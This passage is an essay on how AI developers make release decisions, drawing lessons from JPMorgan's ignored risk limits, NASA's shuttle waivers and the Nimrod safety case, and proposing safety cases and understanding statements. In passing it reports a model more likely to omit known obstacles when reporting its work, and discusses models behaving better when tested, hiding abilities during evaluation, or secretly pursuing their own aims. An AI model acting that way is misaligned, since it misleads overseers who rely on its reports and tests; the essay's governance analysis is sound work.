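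Outsiders also cannot tell what standard the model had to meet. Jain's public remarks include no scores or limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves "a trade-off", which sounds more like an overall judgement than a fixed threshold.

The next release makes the missing numbers more important. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much better at this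 than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness in November that it had rejected in September. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing the limit and the three models' scores on the same test.

### JPMorgan's risk limits

Official inquiries can question witnesses and obtain internal messages, so they reveal more about motives than a company's own account does. In 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a report on how the bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts.

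The office used five main measures of risk, each with a limit or warning level. From January to April 2012, it exceeded these levels on all five measures, more than 330 times in total. Traders, risk staff and senior managers routinely received reports of the breaches, but the Subcommittee found that they largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

More than 330 breaches in four months is about four per working day, and many were probably the same breach continuing from one day to the next. A risk manager could have read every report. Habituation is a better explanation than overload, because people soon stop taking a limit seriously when traders exceed it every day without consequences.

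Having several measures made an unwelcome one easier to dismiss. One of the five measures was value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January, the office exceeded its own limit for this measure and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The bank then approved a new model that cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The bank abandoned the model in May after finding problems with it.

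In February, another measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The forecast was close to the final loss partly by luck, but someone outside the office should have checked a number that large.

The bank had enough tests, since several of its measures gave a correct warning. Commercial pressure was strong because reducing the position would have meant accepting losses immediately. Some traders also valued their positions in a way that hid part of the losses. Removing half of the risk measures would not have solved any of this, but a rule against replacing a measure during a breach might have helped.

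### Waivers for the space shuttle

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a similar build-up of exceptions at NASA. The shuttle had 4,222 parts in the most critical category, those whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. It granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part to meet the normal requirements. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

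Each waiver may have been reasonable on its own, but if every waived part had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on each flight, together they would have caused one about every 310 flights. A manager who approves waivers one at a time never has to decide whether the combined risk is acceptable.

Volume mattered more here than at JPMorgan. Reviewing every waiver each year would have required just over three full-time staff at two hours per review, or about 65 at 40 hours. NASA may therefore have lacked the staff to review them all properly, which would be real overload, but it could still have started with the oldest or most dangerous cases.

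The waivers are evidence of how NASA managed risk rather than a direct cause of the accident, which began with a piece of insulating foam. Habituation is clearest in how NASA treated the foam. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit it, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. After a large piece hit one of Atlantis's booster rockets in October 2002, managers let flights continue, and the deadline for explaining the event slipped until after Columbia's launch. The managers were also under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station by February 2004.

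Nobody had tested what such a large piece of foam would do to the wing. The slide that obscured this was made during the flight, so a better slide could not have undone the earlier years of accepting foam strikes.

### Rules for making the decision

In these cases, the decision-makers usually needed a better way to handle unwelcome evidence, which shorter reports would not have given them. Four rules would help.

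The first step is to set the conditions for release before the results arrive. This is already normal in other kinds of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then analyses the risk and compares it with those criteria. AI developers' policies are much vaguer. All 12 policies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to recognise a severe risk.

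A developer sometimes has to change its conditions because it learns more about the danger. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a trial in which biologists used the model to write instructions for making a difficult virus. It had planned to treat an average below 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The participants averaged 6.6 errors, so the result was reassuring under either limit. A developer that moves a limit should always report the result under both, and if the conclusions differ, its leaders should have to defend the change.

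Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. At JPMorgan, many people received the breach reports but none of them had to act. The study of developers' policies found that it was often unclear who could make the final decision or veto it, and that the median developer scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it names a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's November description of its process requires a safety review before models move from research to internal use and before they move from there to customers. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. It would be clearer if OpenAI specified which determinations the group must review.

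A chief executive always has a commercial interest in a release, so one protection is to require two people to approve it. However, two executives who read the same summary and report to the same board may make the same mistake, so the second approval adds less protection than it seems to.

The developer should therefore also appoint a challenger who has time to read the evidence. At Anthropic, a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticises the capability report before the leaders decide. At the rates used earlier, reading a document like the Opus 5 card and judging its 62 safety evaluations would take about 20 hours, or two and a half working days. A challenger who gets the evidence the evening before the meeting can only comment on the summary. The challenger also needs time to request another test, and the authority to delay the meeting until that test is finished.

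The challenger's main task should be to write the best case for the option the leaders are about to reject. In the experiment described earlier, the only instruction that removed dilution was to consider the opposite conclusion. A named challenger can become a formality if colleagues expect the objections and stop listening, so the owner should have to answer the strongest objection in writing.

Finally, the developer should record any important evidence that it set aside. The table shows what such a record could have contained in four of the cases. The checks in the last column are suggestions made with hindsight, but none would have required unusual knowledge.

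| Evidence set aside | Reason for setting it aside | How to check the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some testers felt that the GPT-4o update was off | Users in the A/B test liked it | Collect examples and ask other people to rate them |
| Five of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, or soon would | They had misunderstood the question or changed their minds | Question the other 11 in the same way |
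| A measure indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion at JPMorgan | A risk manager did not trust it | Have staff outside the office recalculate it |
| Foam hit a shuttle's booster in October 2002 | Earlier strikes had not caused a disaster | Find the cause before the next flight |

The record should include only evidence against the decision, or it will become another long document that nobody reads. Each entry needs an expiry date, after which the owner has to renew it or act on the evidence. NASA's waivers are an example of what can happen without expiry dates.

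An honest record can also embarrass the company or help someone sue it, which gives staff a reason to write as little as possible. Anthropic published the original survey answers as well as the revised ones, and critics used them against it. It would have faced less criticism if it had published only "0 of 16", even though that would have been a less honest record. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting a good record in a developer's favour when something goes wrong.

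### How a safety case organises the evidence

A safety case puts the conditions, evidence and objections into a single argument. It starts with a claim about a particular use, such as "Heron 3 is safe enough to release as a chatbot for the next six months". It then lists the smaller claims that have to be true, with the evidence for each and anything that could defeat it. For example, the claim that Heron 3's filters stop novices would be listed with the result that experts succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts, and with the objection that each expert had only eight hours. Someone must then answer the objection or accept it openly.

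A missing test leaves a visible gap, as it does in the list of claims and measures described earlier. GPT-4o's reviewers might have written that the update "does not encourage users in harmful beliefs" and found that they had no evidence to list under that claim.

Safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, as Anthropic argued about Opus 5 and novel weapons. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it. Anthropic used this argument to justify releasing Opus 5 with filters for known weapons. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. This is the hardest to support with tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

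The structure also shows how doubts add up. If a safety case depends on five independent claims and the team is 95% confident in each, it should be only 77% confident in the whole case. Two separate arguments for the same claim increase confidence in it, but by less if they share a weakness. The team therefore has to consider what could make both arguments fail together, such as a model that hides its abilities during testing.

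A safety case can still be bad. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

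AI developers could make the same mistake more quickly, since a model can write a long, well-organised safety case in minutes. The developer's challenger should choose a few claims and trace each one to the original result without using the model that wrote the case.

### Showing that decision-makers understand

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is becoming less true because developers are under pressure to move quickly and AI systems can write convincing documents. In August, they proposed that decision-makers should state what they understand and show that they understand it.

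The method has two parts. One is an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the safety argument holds together, whether evidence supports it, and whether it agrees with what outsiders know. It also lists simplifications that are false but "true enough". In the Opus 5 case, for example, Anthropic used a model working alone to stand in for a model working with a skilled team. An Understanding Basis would have had to explain why that difference did not matter.

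Each decision-maker then completes a Personal Understanding Statement covering the decision, why they have framed it that way, the system and the setting in which people will use it, and the argument that it is safe. For each of these, they show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. A chief executive might have to predict what would happen if the main filter failed, or say what evidence would make them withdraw the model.

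Decision-makers can rely on experts for some of this, but they have to justify doing so. They also list what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues include a place to record unease, which they treat as a reason to look for a flaw in the argument. GPT-4o's testers could have used such an entry, because they noticed a real problem before they could describe it.

Barrett and colleagues worked through two examples. In one, a fictional company wanted an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people, and the danger was that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The other was the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are so high. The method documented the decision, and looking for gaps in their understanding also led them to change the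 system and the safety argument. In the robot example, they had to consider what would happen if staff discovered harmful code in robots that customers had already bought.

The tests of understanding cover all four subjects and all five abilities, but their developers have not tried them on real decision-makers. Nobody yet knows whether people who pass make better decisions. In a trial, researchers could hide a serious flaw in a fictional safety case and compare how often leaders find it with and without the method.

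The method would also add to the workload. Four subjects and five abilities make 20 combinations, which would take each person five hours at 15 minutes per combination. That is reasonable for a model that might be catastrophic but excessive for a minor update. The method would not prevent a leader who fully understands a danger from accepting it for commercial reasons, though the statement would make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had explained the danger.

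### Overall judgement and fixed thresholds

An advantage of overall judgement is that it can use weak signals that no threshold covers. GPT-4o's testers were right that the model seemed "slightly off", though they could not have expressed this as a score. A threshold can also be based on the wrong measure. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests for an entry-level researcher, but staff who used it every day could describe ordinary research work that it still did badly.

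The psychologist Paul Meehl generally favoured formulas over expert opinion, but he gave a well-known example of when to ignore one. If a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema most weeks, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule its prediction for this week. An AI developer might have equally good reason to ignore a passing score if its staff discovered that the model had found the answers online.

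The argument against overall judgement is that it can justify any decision. JPMorgan's risk staff found reasons to discount each unwelcome number, as NASA's engineers did for every waiver. It is hard to tell afterwards whether such a reason was a genuine exception or a convenient excuse. Judgement can also be inconsistent, as Slovic's handicappers showed, and less accurate than a simple sum, as Dawes found. Anthropic could have defended its verdict on Opus 4.6 with two yes answers in the survey, or perhaps five, because it had never stated a limit.

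Fixed thresholds constrain a developer that wants to release a model, but only if the tests still work. The developer can also weaken this constraint by training the model to pass the tests or by choosing limits it expects to meet. Thresholds are most useful when the danger is well understood and the test is hard to game. For a new kind of danger, a developer may have nothing better than expert judgement.

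Test results and judgement can work together if judgement can tighten the decision more easily than loosen it. A serious concern could then delay the release of a model that passed every test. To release a model that failed one, the owner would need new evidence, the challenger's written response and an entry in the record with an expiry date. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals already allows for such delays. The requirements for releasing a model after a failed test would have made Anthropic explain in advance what evidence could outweigh the saturated tests.

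This rule would cause some unnecessary delays, because a larger group of testers is more likely to include one who raises a concern about a good update. A single concern should therefore trigger a short investigation, perhaps two days long, instead of an automatic veto. If the investigation finds nothing and the tester cannot give an example, the release can continue, with the concern on record.

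The developer can later check its judgement for bias by looking at which way its overrides went. If overrides were equally likely to favour release or delay, ten in a row would all favour release only about once in 1,000 times. Because the rule makes it harder to override in favour of release, even five such overrides in a row should prompt the board to examine the reasons for each one.
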